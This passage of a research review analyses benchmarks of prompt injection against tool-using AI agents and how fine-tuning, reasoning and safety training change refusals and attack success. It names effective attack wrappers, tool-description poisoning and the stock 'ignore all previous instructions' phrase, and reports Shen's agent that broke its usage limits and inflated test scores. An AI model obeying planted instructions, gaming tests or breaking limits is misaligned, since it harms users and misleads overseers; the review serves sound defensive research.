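The attacks came from an online game in which 947 people tried to break the agents. Each player faced one of seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the 210 strongest, or 21 for each agent. Every model in the benchmark faces an agent's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, so

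vulnerability score = sum of all scores / (30 × 21 × 5).

Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models. Turning on reasoning lowered the vulnerability score of most models that offered the option, the exceptions being two very small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. Size made no meaningful difference without reasoning, and larger models were occasionally worse. With reasoning on, larger models did modestly better, mostly because the very smallest did badly. More capable models were generally more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security.

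The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. All 34 models it tests are released models, none is a pretrained version, and no two are known to differ only in their safety training. The comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off is well controlled, but it tests a setting rather than a training step. Providers also often add filters around commercial models. Bazinska and colleagues note that their results for these models describe the whole system, while their results for open models describe the model alone.

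Other features of b3 limit how well its ranking measures resistance to injection. The overall score includes attacks by an agent's own user as well as attacks through outside content. The benchmark doesn't measure how well a model performs its ordinary task, so a model that is bad at using tools could look secure. The players developed their attacks against seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models never faced attacks tailored to them, which may account for part of their advantage.

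### Does following instructions better make a model easier to hijack?

The earlier comparisons of pretrained and post-trained models suggested that better instruction following might either make a model obey planted text or help it keep to its developer's instructions.

Researchers have used instruction-following ability to explain opposite results. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that newer models are more secure because they follow instructions better and so are less likely to confuse the developer's instructions with outside text. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, suggest that the small Qwen3-4B is harder to attack because it follows instructions badly. Neither team measured instruction following separately.

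Both explanations could be right if the effect depends on the attack. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted text in the last tool response of an agent's run and compared smaller and larger models from the same families. Some of the text was an open attempt to override the user's task, and some resembled a normal user request but was meant to change the agent's final output.

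| Smaller → larger model | Success of open override | Success of user-like request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B | 40.5% → 16.0% | 28.3% → 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 37.0% → 31.5% | 9.7% → 16.2% |
| InternLM2.5 7B → 20B | 51.2% → 26.7% | 7.2% → 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 9.5% → 26.0% | 21.8% → 34.7% |

In the three open families, the larger model resisted the open override better but gave in more often to the user-like request. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger alignment with human values and the decline to better instruction following. This fits the finding that models judge the source of text partly by its style. The evidence is modest, since InternLM's rise amounts to roughly five cases out of about 200 per attack. The pattern also doesn't hold for GPT-4o, which was more vulnerable than GPT-4o mini to both kinds of attack.

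Mou and colleagues show how much the wording can matter. Their benchmark, ToolHazard-Bench, has 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments, with an average of about 16 steps per task. They planted instructions in places such as comments and database records, using six wrappers (surrounding text that makes an instruction more convincing). Software inspected the final state of the environment to score both the user's task and the attacker's.

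| Wrapper | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1.2% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| Important template | 51.5% | 23.1% | 73.3% | 32.8% |
| Multi-turn | 33.4% | 24.2% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Decision hijacking | 44.8% | 36.3% | 75.0% | 53.3% |
| Reasoning criteria | 45.0% | 63.2% | 40.0% | 18.6% |
| Tool selection | 59.1% | 32.6% | 73.3% | 54.3% |
| Average attack success | 39.2% | 30.5% | 56.0% | 36.5% |
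| Average score on the user's task | 76.3% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 61.3% |

The attack success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.18% to 59.14% depending on the wrapper. With the basic wrapper, GPT-5 was nearly immune and much safer than Qwen3-8B, but with three of the other wrappers, the much weaker Qwen3-8B was safer. Testing only the basic wrapper would therefore give a misleading comparison. *TRACER* (2026), which proposes a training defence, likewise reports that changing only the wrapper can substantially change attack success.

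Earlier benchmarks used the same style as the basic wrapper, so developers may have trained their models to resist it. Ye and colleagues distinguish between identifying where text came from, which should protect a model whatever the wording, and detecting familiar attack phrases, which fails when the wording changes. The GPT-5 results look more like phrase detection, although some wrappers may just be more convincing than others.

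Part of Qwen3-8B's apparent resistance may be incompetence. It scored 61% on the user's tasks, compared with 76% for GPT-5. Its average attack success rate is lower than GPT-5's, but dividing each model's rate by its average score on the user's tasks reverses the order, giving 0.60 for Qwen3-8B and 0.51 for GPT-5. That adjustment is probably too large, because the attacker's task may need fewer steps than the user's. Even so, Qwen3-8B's lower raw rates are not good evidence that following instructions badly makes a model safe.

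Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 make a better comparison because they did almost equally well on the user's tasks. On average, attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against DeepSeek as against Gemini. Skill at the tasks therefore can't explain the difference, which probably comes from how the developers trained or deployed the models.

Larger comparisons also find little connection between capability and vulnerability. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low partly because they count every draft a participant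 tried, including those never submitted for judging.

More capable models tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how it was trained matter more than its capability. The correlation in *INFUSE* was almost the same (r = −0.28), though that calculation appears to leave out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study.

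*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compares models that are about equally good at the ordinary task. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 42.5% against Qwen2.5-14B (compressed to fit on one graphics card), and 27.1% against Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate therefore differed more between developers than between model sizes.

These results rule out a simple pattern in which more capable models are easier to hijack, and they only weakly support the opposite pattern. The instruction-following argument could still be right, because a capability score combines obedience with reasoning, knowledge and skill with tools. A better test would train one model further on harmless instructions and attack it before and after. The picture-based fine-tuning experiment described earlier did roughly this, and attacks succeeded more often afterwards. This suggests that instruction training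 can increase vulnerability when nothing else in the training teaches the model whose instructions to follow.

### When the attack is in a tool's description

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models against instructions hidden in tool descriptions. They built 1,348 test cases around 45 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

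Unlike the b3 study, this one found that reasoning made models more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off and on:

| Model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

The rise was between 22 and 35 percentage points at every model size. The paper's headline figure of 27.8 points matches the rise for the 8B model. The results don't support the claim that larger models are more vulnerable, since the 14B model was the safest and the 235B model did better than the 32B one.

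Model size can't explain the disagreement, because reasoning failed to help only the smallest models in b3, and a model with 235 billion parameters is not small. The type of attack might explain it. The planted descriptions present the attacker's instruction as a rule that the task requires and give a reason for it, so a model that thinks carefully about what the task requires may be more likely to accept the rule. The b3 attacks are more varied, and neither team tested the other's attacks. A small result from the competition favors reasoning, as replayed attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2 with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%).

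Scoring may also exaggerate the differences between models. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs, so broken tool calls did not count as resistance. But they counted an attack as failed when the agent called the malicious tool instead of the legitimate one the attacker wanted it to call. These cases made up 18.9% of the failed attacks they analysed, even though the malicious tool's description had influenced the agent in each one.

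Other descriptions contain no instruction and only advertise the malicious tool. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents built on four instruction-tuned models called such a tool. The attacker knew the agent's field and its tools in the targeted setting, but neither in the untargeted setting.

| Model | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
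| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The targeted rates were high for every model, while the untargeted rates varied widely. GPT-4o mini's low untargeted rate may not reflect caution, since the model completed only 46.3% of the tasks in that setting.

These attacks contain no forbidden request for the model to refuse, and a system prompt telling the agents to reject suspicious tools lowered the targeted rates by less than seven percentage points. The agents were also told not to disclose the user's personal details, but they gave those details to the malicious tool almost every time they called it. Safety training could plausibly help prevent that disclosure, even if it can't help a model tell an honest tool description from a false one.

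Mo and colleagues didn't test a pretrained model, so their results don't show whether post-training made the agents more or less likely to choose the malicious tool. A pretrained model might choose differently, because instruction tuning and tool-use training both affect how a model matches a request to a tool.

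## How training for tool use changes an aligned model

Tool-use training usually starts from a model that already follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests. Developers train it further on examples of completed tasks, or reward it for completing them. The model gets better at using tools, which helps attackers as well as users, and it may refuse less often. It may also learn to keep strictly to a format for calling tools and reading their results, which could help it ignore planted instructions. If attacks succeed more often after tool-use training, that doesn't prove the earlier safety training has weakened, because the model may only have become better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

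### Harmless demonstrations of web and coding tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested aligned models before and after fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks. They trained three open models on web-browsing demonstrations. They also trained fresh copies of those three, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on demonstrations of solving problems by writing and running code.

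The team built WebDojo, a set of seven imitation websites, to measure safety on the web. Its harmful tasks include buying illegal goods and posting abuse, and the team scored 63 of them. Software checks the web page to see whether the agent finished the task, and counts a refusal if the response opens with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Model | Harmful tasks completed | Refused | Failed without refusing |
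|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.81% → 61.90% | 31.75% → 7.94% | 44% → 30% |
| GLM-4 9B | 26.98% → 53.97% | 3.17% → 4.76% | 70% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.29% → 57.14% | 3.17% → 12.70% | 83% → 30% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, assuming that no run counts as both completed and refused.

After the training, all three models completed at least twice as many harmful tasks, but only Llama refused fewer. Qwen's refusals rose from two tasks to eight while its completions rose from nine to 36, so a drop in refusals can't explain why it completed more. Before the training, Qwen attempted most of the tasks and failed. Greater competence probably explains much of the increase for Qwen and GLM.

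Llama's refusals fell from 20 tasks to five, and its completions rose by 24. At least nine of the new completions must therefore be tasks that it had previously tried and failed. A split like the earlier one between valid calls and compliance gives a rough idea of the proportions:

harmful completion = (1 − refusal rate) × completion rate on tasks not refused

For Llama, the second factor rose from 35% to 67%. Harmful completion would have risen from 24% to 32% if only the refusal rate had changed, and to 46% if only the second factor had. So better completion seems to have mattered more than fewer refusals, even though Llama lost the most refusals of any model. The second factor doesn't measure skill alone, though, because a model that quietly ends a task, or declines in words the software doesn't recognise, counts as having failed.

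The test makes lost refusals hard to see. Its standing instructions tell the web agent to try its best not to reject the user's demands, and GLM and Qwen refused only two tasks each under those instructions before the training, so they had almost no refusals to lose. The paper also measures the web agents' ordinary skill on WebArena-Lite, a much harder set of 165 tasks, where Qwen improved only from 3.03% to 7.27%. Running each model before and after training on WebDojo's own harmless tasks, which are worded like the harmful ones, would measure competence better.

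The coding results are stronger evidence that models refuse less after this training. Hahm and colleagues tested performance on harmless tasks using simulated household chores, which the agent carries out through Python code. They tested safety using 2,085 requests to run dangerous code, such as code that deletes the system file storing user accounts.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful code executed | Harmful requests refused |
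|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All five models refused less often here, although GPT-4o mini kept most of its refusals. Llama is the most informative case because its refusals nearly disappeared and it executed much more harmful code, while its score on harmless tasks did not change. Greater skill is therefore a less convincing explanation for the rise in harmful execution, though moving objects around a simulated house takes somewhat different skills from manipulating system files. Llama's recorded refusals fell by about 13 percentage points and its harmful execution rose by about 23, so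 some of the increase came from requests it had previously neither refused nor carried out.

### The first words of a response

Hahm and colleagues trace the lost refusals to the first few tokens of the response. Before the web training, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". After the training, the model assigned much higher probability to starting its response with an action on the page.

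The team then started each of the fine-tuned Llama's responses with "I can't" and let the model continue. On WebDojo, harmful completion fell from 76.2% to zero, and refusals rose from zero to 100%. The scoring software counts any response that begins this way as a refusal, so the rise in refusals means little. The drop in harmful completion is better evidence that the opening words affect what the model does next. But success on harmless web tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3%, so some of the effect was general disruption. The opening words had much less effect on code, where the model still executed 48.1% of the harmful requests, down from 63.4%.

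(The starting figures in this experiment don't match the main results, which give the fine-tuned Llama 61.9% harmful completion and some refusals on WebDojo. The two may come from different training runs.)

These results show that the model can still refuse harmful requests, but that the training made it less likely to begin a refusal. They don't show why, and the shift in first tokens could be a side effect of learning the format. A model that has learned to open every response with an action will rarely open with "I cannot", whether the request is harmful or merely impossible. Measuring the same probabilities on harmless tasks that the agent cannot complete would help to test this explanation.

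The team also tested whether the fine-tuned agents had lost the ability to detect harmful requests. They trained a probe to separate harmful chat requests from harmless ones and applied it to the agents. The probe still gave high scores to words such as "hacking tools" in the task, but a low score at the last token before the response. When the team added the probe's direction to the model's internal state at that point, the fine-tuned Llama's refusals rose from 0% to 95.9%. *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a chat model's ability to detect harm intact but makes it more compliant in general. As with the probes on Qwen3-4B, high scores on words like "hacking" may show only that the model detects certain words.

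### Similar losses without tools

The agent tasks may not be the cause, because other kinds of further training also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, though smaller ones than after fine-tuning on harmful data. Hahm and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of harmless non-agent data, so their experiment can't separate the effect of agent demonstrations from that of extra fine-tuning in general.

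A much larger survey, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion, but its results support that conclusion less firmly than its summary suggests. It tested 32 open models on harmful chat requests, without tools, and concluded that post-training and distillation may systematically degrade safety. Distillation here means fine-tuning a model on the worked reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1.

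The evidence on post-training comes from comparisons between two finished versions of the same pretrained model, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The reasoning versions were generally easier to manipulate through the user's prompt. Neither version is a pretrained model, so these comparisons don't show whether post-training as a whole makes models less safe.

The effects of distillation vary widely between models. When the attacker added encouraging text to the end of the request, distillation raised the success rate of attacks on a version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 7.9% to 58.6%. Yet it made Qwen3-8B and the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B more resistant to the same kind of attack, and two other Qwen models negligibly more resistant. A pretrained model has few trained refusals to lose, which may be why the result depends partly on the starting point. Llama's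 loss of resistance is large enough to matter to anyone who distils an aligned model and then builds an agent on it, but Li and colleagues did not test such agents.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied a different cause by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions and had another model rate the worst of three answers for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.71 on questions about images and 41.19 on text-only questions. The original model averaged 1.37 on questions about images.

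The model used no tools, despite the paper's title. The training data were deliberately harmful, so the results don't show whether harmless demonstrations weaken safety. Further fine-tuning on harmless answers reduced the damage. The study is more relevant to a developer whose agent data might be contaminated, since a training set with only 10% harmful examples reportedly raised the image score to 39.12. That figure needs checking, because the paper gives the same number and error margin for another experiment, in which all the data were harmful but the team trained fewer parameters.

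### Rewarding successful searches

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched the correct one, with some credit for following the required format. None of the training questions was harmful.

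The team then gave the models 871 harmful requests. A language-model judge scored how firmly each model refused and how safe each search query was, both on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. In some runs, they used a trigger, which is a short instruction or pre-written opening that makes the model search before it can refuse.

| Training and condition | Qwen 7B, refusal | Qwen 7B, query safety | Llama 3B, refusal | Llama 3B, query safety |
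|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then search training | 38.5 | 10.7 | 31.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, then search training | 92.5 | 72.3 | 97.1 | 41.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, then search training, with trigger | 78.4 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 15.9 |
| Instruction-tuned only, with trigger | 75.3 | 37.0 | 79.2 | 22.5 |

The figures with search training are for searches of a copy of Wikipedia. The third row is the average over five versions of the trigger. The last row comes from a separate part of the paper, so small differences between it and the row above may not be meaningful.

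Without the trigger, search training left the instruction-tuned models' refusal scores almost unchanged from 91.8 and 96.2. This differs from Llama's results in the web and coding tests. The trained Qwen often refused and then looked up something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering when asked for help laundering money.

Most of the weakness that the trigger reveals was there before the search training. According to the abstract, search training lowered query safety by up to 68.6% relative to the instruction-tuned models. But that number matches the search-trained Qwen's own drop, from 72.3 without the trigger to 22.7 under the most damaging version of it. With a trigger, the gap between the search-trained and instruction-tuned models in the table is about 4 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. The gap may be larger in other conditions. The paper's charts show the search-trained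 models scoring lower at every model size, and by more with a second training algorithm. The search-trained models also tended to keep making harmful searches where the instruction-tuned ones stopped.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward explains the change. Queries that closely repeat the question tend to find the answer, so training favours them, and the same habit turns a harmful request into a harmful query. As evidence, they found a direction in the instruction-tuned models' internal states that affects how harmful a query is, and the models moved steadily along it during training. In Qwen this direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusal, so a model could keep refusing while its searches became more harmful.

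Qwen2.5 14B did something close to this without a trigger. After search training, it scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for query safety, so someone who read only its answers would have judged it very safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related problem in chat. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on bad security advice framed as educational material, gave misaligned answers up to 29.8% of the time when the prompt contained a particular cue. The rate was zero when GPT-4.1 itself, rather than another model, had written the training answers.

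The top row of the table covers pretrained models that, according to the appendix, went through the search training without any instruction tuning. After that training, they were far less safe than the instruction-tuned models, even when the instruction-tuned models faced the trigger. Failed tool calls, the usual difficulty in comparisons with pretrained models, can't explain the difference, because the search training taught both kinds of model to produce working searches. The comparison also covers harmful requests from an agent's own user, which the three earlier comparisons of pretrained and post-trained models did not.

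This result still calls for some caution because each version had only one training run, and searching for harmful information is milder than acting on it. The judge sometimes wrongly labeled a refined search a refusal, but that error would make the pretrained models look safer than they were. The result does not cover planted instructions, where post-training raised the attack success rate in the one comparison that counted tool calls.

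### When breaking a rule earns more

The search reward never paid the model for causing harm. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied rewards that do favour breaking a rule. In one set of tasks, an agent completes computing jobs using its own machine and an outside service. The instructions limit how much of the service it may use, but the tools don't enforce the limit. The task can always be done within the rules, and yet

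highest reward within the rules < highest reward from breaking them.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on a mixture in which only a quarter of the tasks had this conflict. After 128 training updates, the agent broke the rules in 97.9% of its attempts at the service task, earning a higher reward than any permitted strategy could. The training also made it complete more real work, so a developer looking only at output would have seen an improvement. In a software-repair task, the reported test score rose almost to its maximum while the repairs got worse. The model also broke rules on some tasks where it had broken none before training.

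Nobody attacked this agent or asked it for anything harmful, and refusing would have been the wrong response. The agent ignored limits that were in its instructions throughout. Because the experiment built in a conflict between reward and rules, it can't show how often real tool-use training contains one. It does show that a conflict in a minority of tasks can be enough to cause violations. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each run with a violation reduced violations.

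### Safety training that lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much less erosion. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but carry a hidden risk. For example, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete files, and a careful agent first checks which ones matter.

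Plaut expected four instruction-tuned open models to start out safe and become less so after training for helpfulness. Instead they were unsafe from the start, usually acting at the first opportunity without gathering information. All 15 of the other open models in the study did the same, which suggests that their developers' safety training had not prepared them for this kind of task. Plaut therefore trained the four models for safety first and for helpfulness second, using direct preference optimisation both times, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

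persistence = (*B* − *H*) / (*S* − *H*)

Here *S* is the safety score after safety training alone, *H* the safety score after helpfulness training alone, and *B* the safety score after both. A persistence of 0% would mean that helpfulness training removed all of the safety gain, and 100% that it removed none. Persistence was 84%. Plaut tested the models on tasks they had not trained on and scored them with a different language model from the one used in training, so the models had not simply learned one judge's preferences.

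Several differences could explain why safety lasted here but refusals did not last in Hahm and colleagues' coding agents. Plaut's safety training used tool tasks from the same collection as the later helpfulness training, whereas developers' safety training may have included few or no tool tasks. Plaut's form of preference training also penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations has no such penalty. Finally, the second stage increased helpfulness only slightly, so it may have changed the model too little to remove much of its safety.

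Across all the training combinations, safer models were less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation (*R*² = 0.77). Training for both safety and helpfulness at once produced a model that fell on the same line, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both. Those runs often scored well because the agent looked up the relevant information and then offered the user a choice.

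### Tool formats and planted instructions

The experiments so far in this section used harmful requests, risky tasks or conflicting rewards, and planted instructions might give a different result. The best-known evidence that tool-use training helps comes from an early benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,054 cases in which a tool returns an attacker's instruction, such as a review of a doctor that contains a command to book an appointment.

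The team compared two ways of building an agent. A "prompted" agent receives a long prompt explaining how to write out its thoughts and tool calls. A "fine-tuned" agent uses OpenAI's own interface to run a model that OpenAI trained to call functions. In a harder version of the test, the attacker adds a sentence telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions.

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Prompted, harder version | Fine-tuned, harder version |
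|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.6% | 6.6% | 47.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% | 8.4% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned agents are more resilient. But they list the same model version, gpt-4-0613, for both GPT-4 agents, so the difference between 23.6% and 6.6% comes from how the agent presented the tools and their results, not from extra training. The two GPT-3.5 agents did use different model versions, so other changes between those versions may have contributed to their gap.

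This makes the GPT-4 result more useful in one respect, because the model stays the same and only the set-up changes. Invalid outputs don't explain the lower rate with the dedicated interface, since at least 98.8% of outputs were valid with either interface. The prompted agent didn't lack a warning either, because its instructions told it to avoid tool calls that could harm the user. It receives a tool's result as part of a long text that it continues. A dedicated interface can mark the result as a tool's output in the format used during training, which may make it easier for the model to treat the result as information rather than instructions.

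The cases in which fine-tuned agents did not obey an injected instruction fit this explanation. In one case, the user asked for a note about a budget, and the note contained an instruction to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 repeated the instruction as the note's content but did not act on it, refuse it or warn the user. A prompted Claude 2 agent, by contrast, pointed out that granting access could endanger the home.

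Reading planted text aloud protects the user only if the agent never starts to act on it. Some of the attacks had two steps, first collecting private data and then sending it to the attacker. The fine-tuned GPT-4 took the first step in 10.1% of these cases, and each time it went on to send the data. The format seems to have made the agent less likely to start the attacker's task, but no more likely to abandon it partway.

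Other differences between the interfaces could matter. For example, the prompted agent has to write a thought before each action, which might give the planted instruction another chance to influence it. The attacks were simple by current standards, and the wording that works best against agents has since changed a lot. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's source partly by its style, which is another reason to doubt that a tool format alone would stop a well-written attack.

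The two GPT-4 agents show how a familiar format can affect a model that has already learned it, but not whether learning the format made the model safer. Answering that would require testing one model before and after tool-use training with the same interface. Hahm and colleagues' before-and-after pairs would suit this well, but the published tests on them cover only harmful requests. Their training could plausibly make the models more or less resistant to injection. An agent might learn to treat web pages as data if the pages in its demonstrations contain information but never instructions, or it might learn to act on whatever it reads if the demonstrations always show it acting promptly.

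## Safety training designed for agents

In Plaut's experiment, safety training on tool tasks mostly survived later training for helpfulness, which suggests that the training tasks should resemble the agent's work. Researchers have developed two kinds of such training. Refusal training teaches an agent to decline harmful tasks from its own user, and instruction-priority training teaches it to follow the user over any text in a tool result. Both can sharply reduce attack success, but some versions make the agent much worse at its ordinary work, and some fail once an attacker adapts to them.

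### Teaching agents to refuse harmful tasks

Zhang and colleagues built the AgentAlign training set because models that refused harmful requests in chat often failed to refuse them when acting as agents. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused nearly 90% or more of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful chat requests, but less than 20% of the tasks in AgentHarm.

Realistic training tasks are hard to produce in bulk, because a language model asked to invent them often writes tasks that the available tools can't carry out. The team therefore worked from short sequences of actions, such as searching the web and then managing files:

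1. A language model proposed sequences of up to five actions that could serve one of 64 types of harm. The team kept 240 after checking them by hand.
2. The team wrote several simulated tools for each action, such as three different search engines. Choosing one tool per action turned each sequence into many possible tasks.
3. A language model wrote both harmful and harmless requests from the same sequences, along with borderline ones such as legitimate security testing.
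4. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals of the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones with the simulated tools.

Because harmful and harmless requests share the same sequences, a model can't learn simply to refuse whenever it sees a particular set of tools. The finished set has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from existing tool-use datasets. Fine-tuning three aligned models on it changed their AgentHarm results as follows:

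| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

A prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests had much less effect, raising Ministral's refusal rate only to 0.6% and Qwen's to 44.3%. Two of the three models improved on harmless tasks after the training, so the drop in harm does not seem to come from lost skill. The clearest drawback was that Functionary refused one in eight harmless tasks.

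### A harder test of ordinary skill

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found a much larger drop in tool-use performance. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the AgentAlign data, and its safety rate on AgentHarm rose from 60.8% to 100%. But its success rate on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) fell from 64% to 17%. On API-Bank, which checks whether a model calls the right tool with the right inputs, it fell from 85.6% to 64.8%.

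AgentAlign did not detect this because it measured ordinary skill only on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Those tasks give partial credit and are counterparts of harmful ones, much like the pairs in the training data. The BFCL tasks need a series of actions over several turns, and the agent passes only if it leaves the simulated system in exactly the right state.

Small errors therefore matter much more on BFCL. Suppose a task has five independent steps and training lowers the success rate at each step from 90% to 70%. Average partial credit falls by 20 percentage points, but the share of perfect runs falls from 59% (0.9⁵) to 17% (0.7⁵).

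The models also differed in how capable they were before training. AgentAlign's original three models started with modest scores on harmless tasks and could learn from Mistral Large's demonstrations. Qwen3-4B was already good at calling tools, so its performance had more room to drop.

Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive caution, saying the model largely stopped calling tools. If so, inactivity also explains some of its apparent safety. But they did not fine-tune a copy on AgentAlign's harmless examples alone, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from training on refusals. Training a model to imitate another model's tool use might itself lower performance. In *RAISED*, ordinary fine-tuning on existing tool-use conversations lowered Gemma's success on a set of harmless agent tasks from 61.7% to 17.5%, although the purpose there was to teach the model to resist injections,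 not to refuse harmful users.

### Safety at different points in a conversation

The cold-start study is mainly about when in a conversation the harmful request arrives. Sun and colleagues define depth, *D*, as the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes before that request. At *D* = 0, the harmful request comes first, as in AgentHarm and most other safety benchmarks.

Their benchmark has 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account and a mailbox, and presents each request at eight depths. A language model judged whether the agent took or intended to take a harmful action. The table gives the share of requests handled safely at four of the depths.

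| Model | *D* = 0 | *D* = 1 | *D* = 5 | *D* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

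All seven aligned models were safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start, and much of the gain usually came within the first five tasks. A loss of skill doesn't explain this, because the same kind of task history left average scores on BFCL and API-Bank almost unchanged.

It matters that the agent really completed the earlier tasks. When the team replaced the agent's replies in the history with unrelated text, Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate reached 92%, but its API-Bank score fell from 82% to 53%.

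The earlier requests seem to matter more than the agent's replies. Compared with a history of empty messages, adding only the requests raised safety by 17 percentage points on average, and adding only the replies raised it by 8. Sun and colleagues suggest that a series of ordinary tasks activates a more cautious "agent persona". They found that the model's internal states shift with depth towards those associated with safe behaviour, but this doesn't show what causes the shift.

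The version of Qwen3-4B trained on AgentAlign had the opposite pattern. Its safety rate was highest at *D* = 0, at 91.4%, and between 82% and 86% at greater depths. This may be because its training examples mostly put the harmful request at the start of a conversation. It was still safer than the original model at every depth reported.

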